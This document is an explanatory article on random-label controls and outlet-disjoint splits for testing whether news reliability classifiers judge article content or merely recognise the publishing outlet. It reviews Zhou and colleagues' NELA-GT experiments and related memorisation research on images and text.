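# Random-label controls for telling whether a text classifier reads content or recognises the source

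## Labels borrowed from the outlet, and what a classifier can learn from them

A random-label control tests what a text classifier has learned. Researchers replace the true labels in the classifier's data with arbitrary ones, retrain it and measure how well it still scores. For news classifiers, the test addresses the suspicion that the program recognises which outlet published an article and makes no use of the article's content.

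A text classifier, such as a spam filter, is a computer program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. In research on news, the usual categories are reliable and unreliable, or left, center and right. Researchers give a learning algorithm many articles, each with the label it should receive, and the algorithm adjusts the program (the model) until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the rules by hand.

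Those articles are the training data. A model can reproduce their labels by storing the articles, so researchers hold back other articles, the test data, and measure accuracy on those. Accuracy is the share of test articles for which the model's output equals the gold label, the label that the dataset treats as correct. It needs to be compared with the chance level, the score of a model that has learned nothing. The chance level is 50% when two labels are equally common, but if 70% of the articles are reliable, a model that always outputs "reliable" scores 70%. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) avoided this complication in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* by using equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles.

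### Why an article carries its outlet's label

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts misinformation datasets by whether experts labelled single claims, whole articles or publishers. Finer-grained labels are better but more expensive. Checking an article takes time and expertise, so fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact and GossipCop cover only a limited number, as Zhou and colleagues point out. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) notes that labelling articles for political leaning is both expensive and partly a matter of opinion. It describes one corpus of strongly partisan news in which 754,000 articles were labelled according to their outlet and 1,273 were labelled by hand.

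Most datasets therefore use outlet-level labels, which researchers assign by copying an outlet's rating to every article it published. Machine-learning researchers call this distant supervision, because the label comes from something connected with the article and nobody has inspected the article itself. The dataset that Verhoeven and colleagues built has 4.2 million articles from 488 outlets, so each rating replaces about 8,600 separate judgements on average.

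Two rating bodies supply many of these labels. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for political bias and factual reporting, had reviewed 10,808 outlets by July 2026, according to its page *About This Data*. Its reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet, according to its *Methodology*. AllSides, an American company that shows readers the same story from several political sides, lists more than 2,400 rated sources on its *Media Bias* page. It uses panels of reviewers and surveys of ordinary readers to place each outlet or writer on a five-step scale from Left to Right. AllSides also rates some individual articles, and *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) uses 9,830 of these, but such collections are uncommon. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) gathered seven news datasets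 with AllSides ratings. Two had labels for individual articles, and the other five used the outlet's rating. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) also used outlet ratings to label 17,166 recent articles, because they considered the convention "simple, transparent, and reproducible".

An outlet's label often fits its articles quite well, at least for political leaning. Among the 34,737 articles that Baly and colleagues downloaded from AllSides, 1,080, or about 3%, had a different label from their outlet. AllSides assigned both labels, which may inflate the agreement. Two trained researchers on Wang and colleagues' team labelled 60 short news items themselves, and one matched the outlet's label on 54 and the other on 49. Most of the disagreements were about how much slant an item needs before it stops counting as center.

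Reliability labels fit individual articles less closely, partly because an outlet's rating covers things that no article contains. Under the method that Media Bias/Fact Check has used since January 2025, a quarter of the factual-reporting score depends on whether the outlet discloses its ownership, funding, authors, mission and location. An outlet with a poor rating can also publish sound articles. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 2018 *Daily Mail* report on a lawsuit against the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was accurate and closely resembled coverage by outlets with high ratings, yet it received the label "unreliable" like everything else on the site. Media Bias/Fact Check asks researchers to apply its data only to whole outlets.

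Wrong labels are one problem with labelling articles by outlet. Verhoeven and colleagues also note that a model may learn to identify the outlet and infer the label from that, without inferring anything from what the article says. Even if every article deserved its label, the outlet would still predict it perfectly, so a model that could tell the outlets apart would need nothing else.

### Four outlets and a perfect score

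Suppose a dataset has 24 articles, six from each of four invented newspapers. The Harbour Courier and the Millbrook Ledger have the gold label "reliable", and the Evening Lantern and the Northgate Dispatch have the gold label "unreliable". Each paper has a habit. The Courier opens every article with a dateline (a town's name in capitals, followed by a dash). The Ledger closes with a request for donations. The Lantern puts an exclamation mark in every headline, and the Dispatch covers little except crime.

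Researchers train a model on four articles from each outlet and test it on the remaining two. The model needs only four rules. A dateline or a request for donations means "reliable", and an exclamation mark or a crime story means "unreliable". These rules classify all eight test articles correctly, so the model scores 100%. None of the rules depends on whether the statements in the articles are true.

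If one of the Lantern's test articles accurately reports a council vote under a headline with the usual exclamation mark, its gold label is still "unreliable", and the model's answer of "unreliable" counts as correct. A human fact-checker who read the article carefully would answer "reliable" and be marked wrong.

The habits of these four papers are source cues, meaning wording, formatting or style that identifies the outlet. The most obvious cues are names. Karamshuk, Lokot and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Partisan Slant in News Articles and Twitter during Political Crises*, explain the danger with an imaginary pro-government outlet whose name appears in all its articles. A model trained on them may learn that the name indicates a pro-government slant, which helps it classify other articles from that outlet but not those from other pro-government outlets. Bylines have the same effect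 when a journalist works for only one outlet. Boilerplate, the standard text that an outlet attaches to its articles, can be just as distinctive. *Sampling the News Producers* (2018), for example, records a notice on free republication at the foot of articles from the Daily Caller, an American news site.

Researchers can delete some of the text that identifies an outlet. Baly and colleagues removed the names of authors and outlets before training. Verhoeven and colleagues masked outlets' references to themselves, but note that distinctive bylines, attribution messages and donation requests remained. AllSides takes a similar precaution with human readers, stripping the branding from articles in its blind surveys so that a reader's opinion of the outlet does not affect the rating.

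Punctuation, turns of phrase and favourite topics are much harder to remove, because they are part of the writing, and it is not clear that a researcher should remove them all. An exclamation mark in a headline might be a fair sign of sensational reporting at any outlet, or it might be a habit of the Lantern. If only one outlet in the data uses exclamation marks, a researcher cannot tell which from the data. Verhoeven and colleagues accept that a model should take style into account, as long as it does not depend on the quirks of particular publishers. They see the greatest risk in datasets with few outlets, where a model can easily learn to tell the publishers apart instead of learning the intended task.

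### Splitting by article and splitting by outlet

Whether source cues help a classifier depends on how researchers divide the data. In a random split, they assign articles to the training and test data without regard to publisher, so the same outlet can appear in both. The four-paper example uses a random split, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the default in most studies. The model is then always tested on new articles, but hardly ever on articles from a new outlet.

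In an outlet-disjoint split, researchers assign each outlet, with all its articles, to either the training set or the test set. They might train on the Courier and the Lantern and test on the Ledger and the Dispatch. Rules about datelines and exclamation marks don't help on this test set, since neither test paper uses them. The model has to guess unless it has learned something that the Ledger shares with the Courier, or the Dispatch with the Lantern.

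The procedure depends on how many outlets are available. Karamshuk and colleagues had five outlets from each of three political camps, so they trained on four from each camp, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every outlet had been tested. Baly and colleagues had 73 outlets and used the same 1,200 test articles, from 12 outlets, for both the random split and the outlet-disjoint split. The model could train on other articles from those 12 outlets only in the random split. Because the test articles were the same, a difference between the two scores cannot come from one test set being easier.

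The outlet-disjoint split also has a practical advantage. Anyone who wants to block known unreliable outlets can keep a list of them, as Zhou and colleagues observe. A classifier is useful for outlets not yet on the list, and a random split gives almost no information about how well it performs on those.

A classifier may score lower on unseen outlets because it relied on source cues that no longer help, or because it learned something real about content that does not carry over. For example, a model trained on websites that sell miracle cures may learn to recognise false medical claims and then fail on a site that spreads election rumours, even though it never relied on the outlet's identity. Random labels avoid this ambiguity by keeping the outlets in the same training and test sets and changing what the labels stand for.

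### Two ways to randomise the labels

Researchers can draw the random labels once for each outlet or separately for each article. The table shows both methods for the four papers, with R for "reliable" and U for "unreliable".

| Outlet | Gold label | Per-outlet random label | Per-article random labels, articles 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Courier | R | R | R, U, U, R, U, U |
| Millbrook Ledger | R | U | U, R, R, R, U, R |
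| Evening Lantern | U | R | R, U, R, U, U, R |
| Northgate Dispatch | U | U | U, R, R, U, R, U |

Per-outlet random labels keep each outlet tied to one label in both training and test data, but break the link between label and reliability. The researchers shuffled the four gold labels among the four papers. The Ledger is now labelled "unreliable" and the Lantern "reliable", while the other two kept their labels by luck. A model that relies on source cues still scores 100%, because it learns that a request for donations means "unreliable" and an exclamation mark means "reliable". A model that could detect only reliability would score 50%, because each new label covers one reliable paper and one unreliable one. Any score above chance must therefore come from features that distinguish the papers.

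Shuffling the labels among only four outlets doesn't always work. Two R's and two U's can be assigned to four outlets in six ways. One is the original arrangement, and another reverses every label. In both cases reliability still separates the labels perfectly, so the control fails. With a hundred outlets either result is almost impossible, although a shuffle may still match the gold labels slightly more or less than half the time.

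Per-article random labels keep the texts and the set of possible labels unchanged but break the label's link to the content and the outlet. The Courier's six articles now carry a mixture of R and U, so recognising the Courier does not help a classifier label a new article from it. A powerful model can still memorise the labels of the 16 training articles, but this does not help it on the test, where its expected score is 50%. Scores on eight test articles can be far from 50%, since random guessing gets six or more right about one time in seven, but the spread narrows as the number of test articles grows.

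Zhou and colleagues applied per-outlet random labels to news reliability in 2021. The question in any such experiment is how much of a classifier's score comes from recognising the source, and what result would show it. A high score on per-outlet random labels proves that a model can recognise outlets well enough to predict labels from them. It is harder to establish whether the same model does this when trained on gold labels, which can also be learned from the content.

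## News reliability: giving each outlet a random label

Zhou and colleagues suspected that models for detecting unreliable news scored well because of flaws in the datasets. They examined three datasets and ran the random-label control on one of them.

Some flaws do not involve the outlet. In FakeNewsNet, fact-checking websites labelled each article individually. Zhou and colleagues gave a simple model only the words in the titles, and it was about 78% accurate. A much larger language model that also received the articles reached 81%. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" were mainly celebrity names, including Brad, Pitt and Jenner, while "season" and "awards" counted towards "reliable". Most of the unreliable articles that the fact-checkers had picked were celebrity clickbait, so a famous name in the title predicted the label.

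In r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, each post takes its label from the forum where it appeared. A simple word-based model scored 86.91% there, slightly above the 86.44% that the dataset's creators had reported for a language model. One of the word-based model's strongest predictors was "psbattle", a tag that opens the posts in a photo-editing forum. The tag is a source cue because it identifies the forum but doesn't indicate whether a post is true.

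### The articles and their labels

For the control, Zhou and colleagues used NELA-GT-2018, a dataset that Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name. Its articles come straight from the outlets, so fact-checkers' choices don't affect which ones it contains. A program checked each outlet's news feed twice a day from February to November 2018 and stored nearly everything it found, which came to 713,534 articles in English from 194 outlets. The outlets range from the BBC to conspiracy sites such as Infowars. The number of articles per outlet also varies widely, from 10 to 31,842 among the 40 outlets for which Nørregaard and colleagues found no rating.

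The labels come from the next year's edition of the dataset, *NELA-GT-2019*. Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2020) derived them from Media Bias/Fact Check by a fixed rule. An outlet is unreliable if the website lists it as a conspiracy or pseudoscience source, or rates its factual reporting as low or very low. It is reliable if the rating is high or very high, and mixed if the rating is mixed. Zhou and colleagues' task has only the reliable and unreliable labels, with none for mixed outlets.

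Discarding articles balanced the two labels but left the numbers of outlets unequal. In the evaluation data, about 69% of outlets had the more common label but supplied only half of the articles, so outlets with the other label had more than twice as many articles on average.

### Three models and a shuffle

The simplest of the three models was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words it finds. It received only the titles. The other two were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 neural network that had learned general patterns of English from a large body of text before Zhou and colleagues trained it on news. One received only titles, and the other received the title and the article, up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a few hundred words.

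The full-text version also went through its training data ten times, and the title version only three. The extra training could explain part of the difference between their scores, although Zhou and colleagues found in preliminary runs that such settings had little effect.

The control kept the random split but shuffled the gold labels among the outlets. The table gives the percentage of articles each model classified correctly. The last column is from a separate experiment with gold labels and an outlet-disjoint split. Its figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

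| Model | Gold labels, random split | Per-outlet random labels, random split | Gold labels, outlet-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.45 | 66.29 | 67.18 (4.13) |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.22 | 74.37 | 70.40 (4.28) |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.94 | 95.04 | 80.36 (11.91) |

RoBERTa trained on the full text lost less than two points when each outlet's label was random. The two title-only models lost about 11 points each. Amazon, where three of the five researchers worked, stated in a summary of the paper that models trained on random labels came within 2% of those trained on true labels, but this is correct only for the full-text model.

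A title has perhaps a dozen words and rarely has room for an outlet's name, a byline or a request for donations. RoBERTa still reached 74% on the random labels from titles alone, which suggests that headline style and choice of topic identify many outlets. Given the full text, which adds the more obvious cues, RoBERTa predicted the random label of almost every article.

### Whether the labels were still balanced

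How impressive the random-label scores are depends on the chance level, which shuffling can change. Before the shuffle, each label covered half of the articles. Afterwards, about 69% of outlets still have the more common label, but they are now a random mixture of large and small outlets, so on average they supply about 69% of the articles. Unless the researchers rebalance the data, a model that always predicts the more common label would then score about 69% on average.

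Zhou and colleagues also list 50% as the score for this constant answer in the random-label experiment, which implies that the labels were balanced. Their paper does not describe a rebalancing step, but their code instructions include a separate command for creating the random-label data, which could rebalance the labels. The results also suggest that they restored the balance. Logistic regression scored 66.29%, and a model trained on data with a 69% majority would rarely score below the 69% that the constant answer would get. Alternatively, the shuffle may have left the labels nearly even by chance.

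The uncertainty about the chance level matters most for the title-only models. RoBERTa's 74.37% is strong if chance is 50%, but modest if chance is 69%. The full-text score of 95.04% is far above both. Zhou and colleagues report only one score per model for the control, so it is also unclear how much the scores would vary between shuffles.

### What a model could do and what it does

Zhou and colleagues infer from the similar scores that the models bypass the real task and "are just memorizing the site identities". The control supports only the weaker conclusion that a model trained on gold labels could reach a similar score from source cues alone.

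The random-label score comes from a separately trained model, so it does not show whether the model trained on gold labels relies on recognising outlets. Suppose ten of the outlets promote miracle cures and all ten have the gold label "unreliable". A model trained on gold labels can learn one rule for all ten, that miracle cures mean "unreliable". After the shuffle, some of the ten are "reliable" and the rule no longer works, so the new model has to learn what distinguishes each site from the others. Its score measures how well a model does without the broad rule. The first model may have used that rule, the habits of individual outlets or both.

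The two similar full-text scores are only limited evidence that the gold-trained model ignores content. Source cues alone are enough for 95% accuracy, so any other information can add at most five points. Content could influence a large share of the model's answers and barely change its accuracy, because source cues would have classified most of those articles correctly anyway.

This distinction has a precedent in research on images. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained neural networks on pictures with real labels, pictures with random labels and pure visual noise. The networks could memorise the random data, but they learned the real data differently. The researchers trained a network 100 times from different starting points and checked it after one pass through the data. With real data, it classified some pictures correctly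 almost every time and others almost never, as expected if it was learning patterns that some pictures fit better than others. With random data, the pictures differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks do not simply memorise real data, even though they can.

The comparison with news is limited because random labels on individual pictures have no pattern and must be memorised one by one, whereas a network can learn per-outlet random labels from the habits that an outlet's articles share. Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. In news, the simplest pattern may be an outlet's name or a standard closing line. If so, a model trained on the gold labels would learn source cues early.

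The title-only models did about 11 points better on gold labels than on random ones. The difference may come from information about reliability, but a model that only recognised outlets could show it too. If such a model confuses two conspiracy sites, it still predicts the correct gold label because both are unreliable, whereas their random labels often differ, so the same confusion produces errors.

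### Testing on outlets the models had not seen

Zhou and colleagues ran the outlet-disjoint test with five random divisions of the outlets. Logistic regression scored about 10 points lower than on the random split, RoBERTa with titles about 15 points lower, and RoBERTa with full text about 17.

The full-text result varied widely with the choice of outlets, from below 60% in the worst of five runs to above 90% in the best. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about 66% to 95%, so the apparent advantage over the title-only models could be due to chance.

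All the averages are nevertheless clearly above 50%. A model that had only memorised outlets and their labels would have to guess in this test, so the literal claim that the models only memorise outlets is wrong here. The models in the random split had the same design and kind of gold labels, so they presumably learned some of the same transferable patterns, but it is unknown how much they relied on them when source cues were also available.

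Zhou and colleagues also classified each outlet by majority vote over a model's answers for its articles. Logistic regression was right for 79.28% of outlets. RoBERTa was right for 87.83% with titles and 85.14% with full text, so the full text gave no advantage here. Always choosing the more common label would have been right for 69.29%. Accuracy was lower for outlets with fewer than 100 articles, which is a practical problem because a newly founded site has published very little. Some outlets with more than 1,000 articles were also misclassified.

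### Why some new outlets were easier than others

Zhou and colleagues thought that the large variation might depend on whether a new outlet resembled a familiar one. To test this, they used the list of numbers, or vector, into which RoBERTa converts each article before choosing a label. They measured how far each new outlet's vectors were from those of every outlet in the training data, leaving out outlets with fewer than 100 articles. They then calculated a similarity score for each new outlet:

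similarity score = distance to the nearest training outlet with the opposite label ÷ distance to the nearest training outlet with the same label

If a new unreliable outlet is at distance 8 from the nearest reliable outlet and 2 from the nearest unreliable one, its score is 4. A score above 1 means that the outlet's closest match in the training data has the same label.

By every measure, the ten new outlets that RoBERTa classified most accurately were closer to training outlets with the same label than the ten it classified least accurately. With straight-line distance, the average score over the five splits was 11.59 for the top ten and 5.79 for the bottom ten. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of the vectors, gave 210.72 and 82.91. Two further measures, which account for both the average and the variation of an outlet's articles, gave 7.78 against 4.20 and 29.07 against 14.95.

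This result is consistent with the model treating a new outlet like the familiar outlets it resembles, but the test is partly circular. The vectors come from the same model whose accuracy the researchers wanted to explain, and training moves the vectors of articles with the same label closer together. When the model classifies a new outlet correctly, for whatever reason, that outlet's articles will usually be near others with the same label. Vectors from a model not trained on reliability labels would have made a fairer test.

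Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to reduce these distances directly, aiming to improve performance on new outlets, but preliminary results showed no significant improvement. The researchers suggest that it may be very hard for such models to extract features of reliability, and that the models may learn features of particular outlets instead.

### What carries over to a new outlet

Ideally, the scores on new outlets would mean that the models learned features of content that distinguish reliable reporting, such as whether an article attributes its claims to named people. None of Zhou and colleagues' experiments isolates such features, and several other things the models may have learned could also explain the scores.

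A model can use topic to classify stories from outlets it has never seen. When Zhou and colleagues looked for title words associated with correct and incorrect answers, they found many sports words among the correct answers and mostly political words among the incorrect ones. If reliable outlets in the data publish more sport, a model can learn to label sports stories "reliable". Topic also helps with unreliable outlets, because Gruppi and colleagues counted every conspiracy or pseudoscience site as unreliable. A model that recognises stories about secret plots or miracle cures will do well on such sites, where the topic is at least closely related to the reason for the label, but recognising those topics will not help it with a false report about a tax bill.

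Style can also carry over from one outlet to another, because outlets of the same type often write alike. Many unreliable outlets may use emotional headlines or a blogger's informal tone, but these features don't make any particular article false. A model that relies on them has learned more than a list of outlets, but would still misjudge a false report written in a sober style.

Some text appears at more than one outlet. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Different Spirals of Sameness*, searched the same 713,000 articles for near-identical texts published within a few days of each other. They found that 160 of the 194 outlets had copied an article or had one copied. An outlet-disjoint split can therefore put the original in the training data and the copy in the test data. It can also separate outlets that have the same owner, such as Infowars and Prison Planet, which count as two outlets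 although the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones runs both.

Horne and colleagues grouped the outlets into five communities by who copied from whom, such as mainstream American outlets or right-wing and conspiracy sites. Their counts add up to about 36,800 copied articles, and 78% of the copying was between outlets in the same community. Copying therefore often connects similar outlets, but there is too little of it to explain the scores. The copies and their originals make up at most about a tenth of the collection. A model that classified all of these articles correctly and guessed on everything else would score about 55%. The share could be higher in Zhou and colleagues' balanced sample, and the count leaves out articles that reuse only a few paragraphs.

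A more recent experiment tested whether training on outlet-level labels helps a model classify individually labelled articles. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained BERT, a language model closely related to RoBERTa, on NELA-GT-2019 with only outlet-level labels, then tested it on FakeNewsNet. Its macro-averaged F1 score was 0.600, against 0.768 for a model trained on FakeNewsNet itself. This score runs from 0 to 1, reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and gives the two labels equal weight. Some information may have carried over from outlets to articles, but not much. FakeNewsNet can also include articles from outlets the model had already seen, so the result does not rule out source cues.

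### Direct evidence from a gold-trained model

Inspecting a model trained on gold labels is a more direct way to find out what it uses. This is easy with logistic regression, because the weights are readable. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, did so in a partial replication of Zhou and colleagues' work, training models on the titles and text of 10,000 articles from NELA-GT-2019.

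They first repeated the comparison of splits. Logistic regression scored 83.75% on a random split and 74.48% on a split where no outlet appeared in both the training and test sets. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, dropped from 91.3% to 75.4%. DistilBERT's advantage almost disappeared on new outlets, which suggests that much of it came from recognising familiar outlets better. They did not repeat the random-label control.

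Several of the 50 most heavily weighted words and phrases in the logistic regression were names of outlets. "Tass", the Russian state news agency, ranked third, "ap" seventh and "natural news" ninth, and Breitbart, MSNBC, CNN and RT were also on the list. So were "this article was" and "read more", which look like boilerplate. This is good evidence that a model trained on the gold labels uses source cues. The names are imperfect cues because they can also appear in other outlets' articles, for instance when a website republishes an AP report or attacks CNN.

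The weights do not show how much of the accuracy depends on these names, because a word can have a large weight but occur in very few articles. Bašić and colleagues also applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's answer by changing the input and observing the effect. When they averaged its estimates over all articles, "tass" was the only outlet name in the top 50, at rank 30. They regard this as a failure of SHAP, because it missed names with large weights. The names may also have ranked low because they affect only a small share of articles, which lowers their average contribution.

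Neural networks such as DistilBERT and RoBERTa have no comparable list of weights. Bašić and colleagues examined several dozen SHAP explanations for DistilBERT, and many highlighted punctuation marks and words such as "and" or "it". Running SHAP on the whole dataset would have taken too much computation, so they could not rank words by their overall influence on DistilBERT's predictions.

### Later articles and later models

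Articles from different outlets can also cover the same event. On 1 and 2 October 2018, more than 60 outlets in the dataset published over 100 articles about the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. A model that learns to associate an event with a label during training might give that label to other articles on the same event, even when they come from a new outlet.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues took five models, each trained on 2018 articles from a different split of the outlets, and measured their accuracy on each month of 2019. They found no clear relationship between accuracy and the time separating the training and test articles. The models may not have memorised events, or the events may have been poor clues because reliable and unreliable outlets covered the same ones. Zhou and colleagues still recommend separating training and test data by date as well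 as by outlet, since stronger models might memorise events and an upheaval such as the COVID-19 pandemic could change the result.

Kishi and colleagues found a much larger difference between 2019 and 2020. Their BERT model scored 0.787 on a random split of 2019 articles and 0.613 on articles from 2020. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because the datasets differ in more than date. The 2020 dataset covers 519 outlets, about twice as many as the 2019 one, so many were new to the model. The share of articles labelled "unreliable" also rose from 22% to 52%. New outlets alone could plausibly explain the drop, given how far scores fell in the outlet-disjoint experiments.

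All of these figures come from English-language news published between 2018 and 2020 and from models designed in 2018 or 2019. Neither Bašić and colleagues nor Kishi and colleagues trained a model on per-outlet random labels, so the 95% still applies only to RoBERTa on 2018 articles. Language models have since become far more capable, which could make them better at both recognising outlets and judging content.

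## Random labels for each article on its own

When every article has its own random label, a model can match its training labels only by memorising the articles one by one.

The best-known experiment of this kind used images. Neural networks often have more adjustable numbers (parameters) than training examples, so in principle they could memorise their data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether they can do so in practice, using CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every label with one of the ten categories, chosen at random, and trained several networks with the usual settings. The table gives the results in percent, alongside the same networks' test scores on true labels.

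| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Simple network, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| Simple network, one hidden layer | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

Every network memorised nearly all of the 50,000 random labels, but none did noticeably better on new pictures than the 10% expected from guessing. The result was similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A larger network matched 95.20% of the random labels in training and scored 0.11% on the test, where guessing gives 0.1%. Training accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a network has learned anything general, since the small Inception network scored 100% in training with both true and random labels.

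Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising doesn't require a large network. For n training examples, each described by d numbers, a network with one hidden layer can reproduce any set of labels with only 2n + d parameters. The first d parameters combine each example's numbers into a single score, with a different score for each example. The hidden layer has one unit per example, and each unit outputs zero for scores below its threshold. If the examples are sorted by score, the thresholds can be set so that the first unit responds to every example, the second to all but the first, and so on. The first unit's weight then sets the output for the first example, the second unit's weight corrects the output for the second example without changing the first, and so on. The n thresholds and n weights are the other 2n parameters.

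For 10,000 articles described by counts of 5,000 words, the total is 25,000 parameters, while RoBERTa has more than 100 million. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, but the experiments show that ordinary training can find them. The proof also assumes that all the examples differ, which is often untrue of news articles.

### Random labels on sentence pairs

Language models can memorise random labels on text too. In *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) used 367,388 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence either follows from the first or contradicts it. In one pair, the first sentence describes a boy jumping on a skateboard on a bridge, and the second says he is doing a skateboarding trick. The researchers gave each pair one of two labels at random, then trained three small transformers (the same type of network as BERT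 and RoBERTa) for up to 500 passes through the data.

The smallest model, with a single layer, matched about 87% of the labels when its vocabulary had 611 word pieces and more than 98% when it had 18,336. The other two models, with four layers each, scored 94% and 97% with the smallest vocabulary and reached 100% with larger ones. A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer pieces, and Kharitonov and colleagues concluded that shorter sequences are easier to memorise. These are all training accuracies, because the researchers were studying memorisation rather than performance on new pairs.

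The number of training passes also matters. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on news for at most ten, far fewer than 500. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that when some labels were wrong, BERT learned the general pattern quickly but memorised the wrong labels only after a long delay. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues found something similar with images in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Their networks assigned many of the randomly labelled pictures to the correct category before memorising them. Low training accuracy on random labels may therefore mean only that training stopped early. The delay could differ when every label is random, since there is no general pattern to learn first.

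### One dataset under three names

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, compared random labels with real sources. They used images, but the design carries over easily to news. Their main task was to identify which of three datasets a picture came from. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, while CC and DataComp draw on the wider internet. A dataset's name works like an outlet-level label, because all the pictures in the dataset share it. A network trained on a million pictures from each dataset identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures. Guessing gives 33.3%, and 20 researchers who tried the task averaged 45.4%.

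To see what memorising alone would look like, Liu and He drew three pseudo-datasets at random from YFCC, without using any picture twice, and trained a network to tell them apart. Because each picture was in its set only by chance, the set's name was a random label for that picture.

The network reached 100% training accuracy with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pictures per set, but failed to learn the labels at all with 100,000. Liu and He repeated the test with data augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random, for example by cropping them, so that the network rarely trains on the same picture twice. Training then failed at 10,000 pictures per set. The network scored about 33% on new pictures, even when its training accuracy was 100%.

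On the real datasets, by contrast, more pictures and more augmentation made the network more accurate. With 10,000 pictures from each dataset and no augmentation, it identified the source of 43.2% of new pictures. Accuracy rose to 76.8% with a million pictures from each, and to 84.7% when augmentation was added. A tiny network with about 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%, although it was far too small to memorise three million pictures. The networks must have learned features that many pictures from one dataset share.

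The test scores are stronger evidence for this than the training failures. Liu and He's network failed to learn random labels for 300,000 pictures, whereas Zhang and colleagues' network learned most of the random labels for 1.28 million. Augmentation does not always prevent memorising. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), a network trained with augmentation learned random labels for all the training pictures in CIFAR-100, a set with 100 categories. Whether memorising fails evidently depends on the network and the training settings as well as the amount of data.

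The CIFAR-100 experiment also shows that a network can learn about content from meaningless labels. The researchers tested how well the network's internal features predicted the true categories of new pictures. The predictions were correct for 42.7% of pictures after training on random labels with augmentation, 5.0% after the same training without augmentation, and 16.6% in an untrained network. A network that scores at chance on random labels may therefore still have learned something about the pictures.

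### Text collections

Two studies of text together come close to Liu and He's comparison. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) used three real sources, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which are collections of web pages for training language models. Their creators filtered the same public archive of the web in similar ways. A language model with 160 million parameters still identified the right collection for 74.8% of new texts, compared with 33.3% by guessing.

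The model was right about 87% of the time when choosing between only C4 and FineWeb, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Removing line breaks, list markers and other formatting lowered the model's accuracy to 72.4%. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies scored 63.5%. Formatting was an important clue to the source, but the model could also use wording and content.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested texts from a single source that had been randomly divided into two sets. They were checking research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in a language model's training data. Such research needs one set of texts that were in the training data and another set that were not. If the sets differ in some obvious way, a method can separate them without detecting anything about the model.

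Meeus and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to separate the sets using only how often each word appeared. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text from one set above a random text from the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. When researchers had collected the two sets at different times, the AUC ranged from 0.60 to more than 0.99, and years such as 2014 and 2023 were among the most useful words. When the sets came from a random division of one source, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 for all seven sources tested. Per-article random labels should give this result, although a word-count classifier is much weaker than the networks in Liu and He's test.

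Removing repeated texts from only one set can spoil a random division. In one dataset that Meeus and colleagues examined, the creators had removed texts from the unseen set if more than 20% of their seven-word sequences also appeared in the seen set, but had left the seen set as it was. The AUC rose to 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for computer code, probably because the texts left in the unseen set were unusual. Anyone who removes repeated news articles should therefore do so across the whole collection, before drawing any labels.

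### A random label beside the true one

In the experiments so far, the model trained on random labels did not also learn the true ones, so it may behave differently from a model in normal use. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) gives every training picture both a true label and a random one. The main network learns only from the true labels. A small extra layer, the random label prediction head, learns to predict the random label from the numbers the network computes for each picture. Errors on the random labels change only the head, so measuring memorisation this way does not affect the network.

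On ImageNet, Becker and colleagues used 100,000 different random labels, each shared by about 13 pictures. By the end of training, the head predicted the random label correctly for about 70% of the training pictures, compared with 0.001% for guessing. A head attached to an untrained network could not learn the labels, so the network must have become able to tell individual pictures apart while it was learning the true categories. This does not prove that the network uses details that identify individual pictures when it chooses a category. The percentage also depends on the size of the head.

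The researchers then added a penalty that discouraged the network from producing numbers the head could use. Test accuracy on the true categories rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. To check that the gain came from reduced memorisation, they repeated the experiment with new random labels before every pass through the data. The head's accuracy stayed near chance, because what it learned in one pass didn't help in the next, and the penalty no longer improved the network's test accuracy.

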